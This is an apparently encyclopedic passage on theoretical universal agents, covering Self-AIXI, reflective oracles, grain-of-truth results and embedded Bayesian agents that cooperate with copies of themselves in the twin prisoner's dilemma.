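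Catt and colleagues also tested approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI on five small environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

AIMU's definition doesn't change in this framework. It still achieves the highest possible value in μ, and Catt and colleagues use that value as the standard in their self-optimizing theorem.

For Self-AIXI to learn to predict itself, its own policy should be among its hypotheses. Catt and colleagues assume this condition, which is the grain-of-truth condition applied to the agent itself, and leave the choice of policies to later work. They point out that the mixture ξ can be added to the environments it averages over. This leaves the mixture unchanged, because averaging ξ with itself gives ξ. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to its list of policies is harder, because the addition changes what the agent predicts about itself.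 That can change how the agent acts, and the policy on the list may then no longer be its own.

### Reflective oracles

Agents that try to predict one another have the same difficulty. Each agent's hypotheses need to include the best strategies of the others, who are also reasoning about that agent. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this problem in 1993.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles as a tool for solving this problem. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether another program will print 1 with a probability above 1/2. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below this threshold, but may answer at random when the probability equals it.

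This freedom prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

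An agent can have consistent beliefs about others like itself if its hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. A program of this kind also computes the agent's own best policy, so its hypotheses can include a world full of such agents. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) construct a class that contains every computable strategy and a best strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. They say that a 2016 conference version of their work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and that the new version does. They also use the construction to give a self-predicting agent consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers the question Catt and colleagues left open.

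Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in a known, endlessly repeated game reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game can reach the same result with Thompson sampling. Reflective oracles can be limit computable, so a program can approximate these agents by revising its answers. Wyeth and Hutter regard the version of AIXI with such an oracle as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but consider its unlimited use of computation a serious limitation.

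AIMU still appears here as the agent that knows both the game and the other players' strategies, which are part of its μ. The Thompson-sampling agents provably approach its performance.

### How predicting oneself allows cooperation

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an identical copy. Orseau's multi-slot framework excludes this game because copies cannot interact in it. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0.

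Suppose AIXI assigns probability p to its opponent cooperating. Cooperating is worth 0.6p and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p, which is higher for every p, so AIXI defects. It uses the same p for both actions because it does not treat its own choice as evidence about the environment. Two copies of AIXI playing each other therefore both defect, and each gets 0.2. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, so consistent beliefs about other players do not by themselves produce cooperation.

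The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues assign weights to "universes" instead of environments. A universe is a rule that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, and it includes how the agent and any other agents learn. The agent updates these weights based on everything it does and observes. It uses the resulting predictions to choose actions, either by planning or by improving on the policy it has learned to predict. As with joint AIXI, the agent's own action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

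If such an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, whether it cooperates or defects, then cooperating is worth 0.6q and defecting is worth 0.2q + (1 − q). The agent therefore cooperates if q is above about 0.71. For an exact copy, q is 1, so cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting is worth 0.2.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes already favours this kind of similarity. If two agents share a 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe needs to include it only once, while two unrelated programs of that length would take about 2,000 bits. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always makes the agent's policy and its environment informative about each other. The similarity can come from a common origin, as when two AI systems are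 built on the same base model, or from separate agents arriving at similar solutions to a task.

Their main theorem on behaviour assumes a grain of truth, which they obtain for their universal agents by using reflective oracles. Under this assumption, the agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This does not guarantee cooperation. If two agents always defect, they only see what happens when they defect, so they may never correct a mistaken belief that the other would exploit cooperation.

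AIMU has no direct counterpart in this framework. An agent that knew its universe would already know the probabilities of its own actions, so it could not treat the universe as fixed while it looked for a better policy. The closest equivalent is what Meulemans and colleagues call an "embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given the true similarities between the agents. But if two copies are certain to cooperate, their universe assigns no probability to what one would do if the other defected, so whether cooperation is best depends on an assumption about a case that never occurs.
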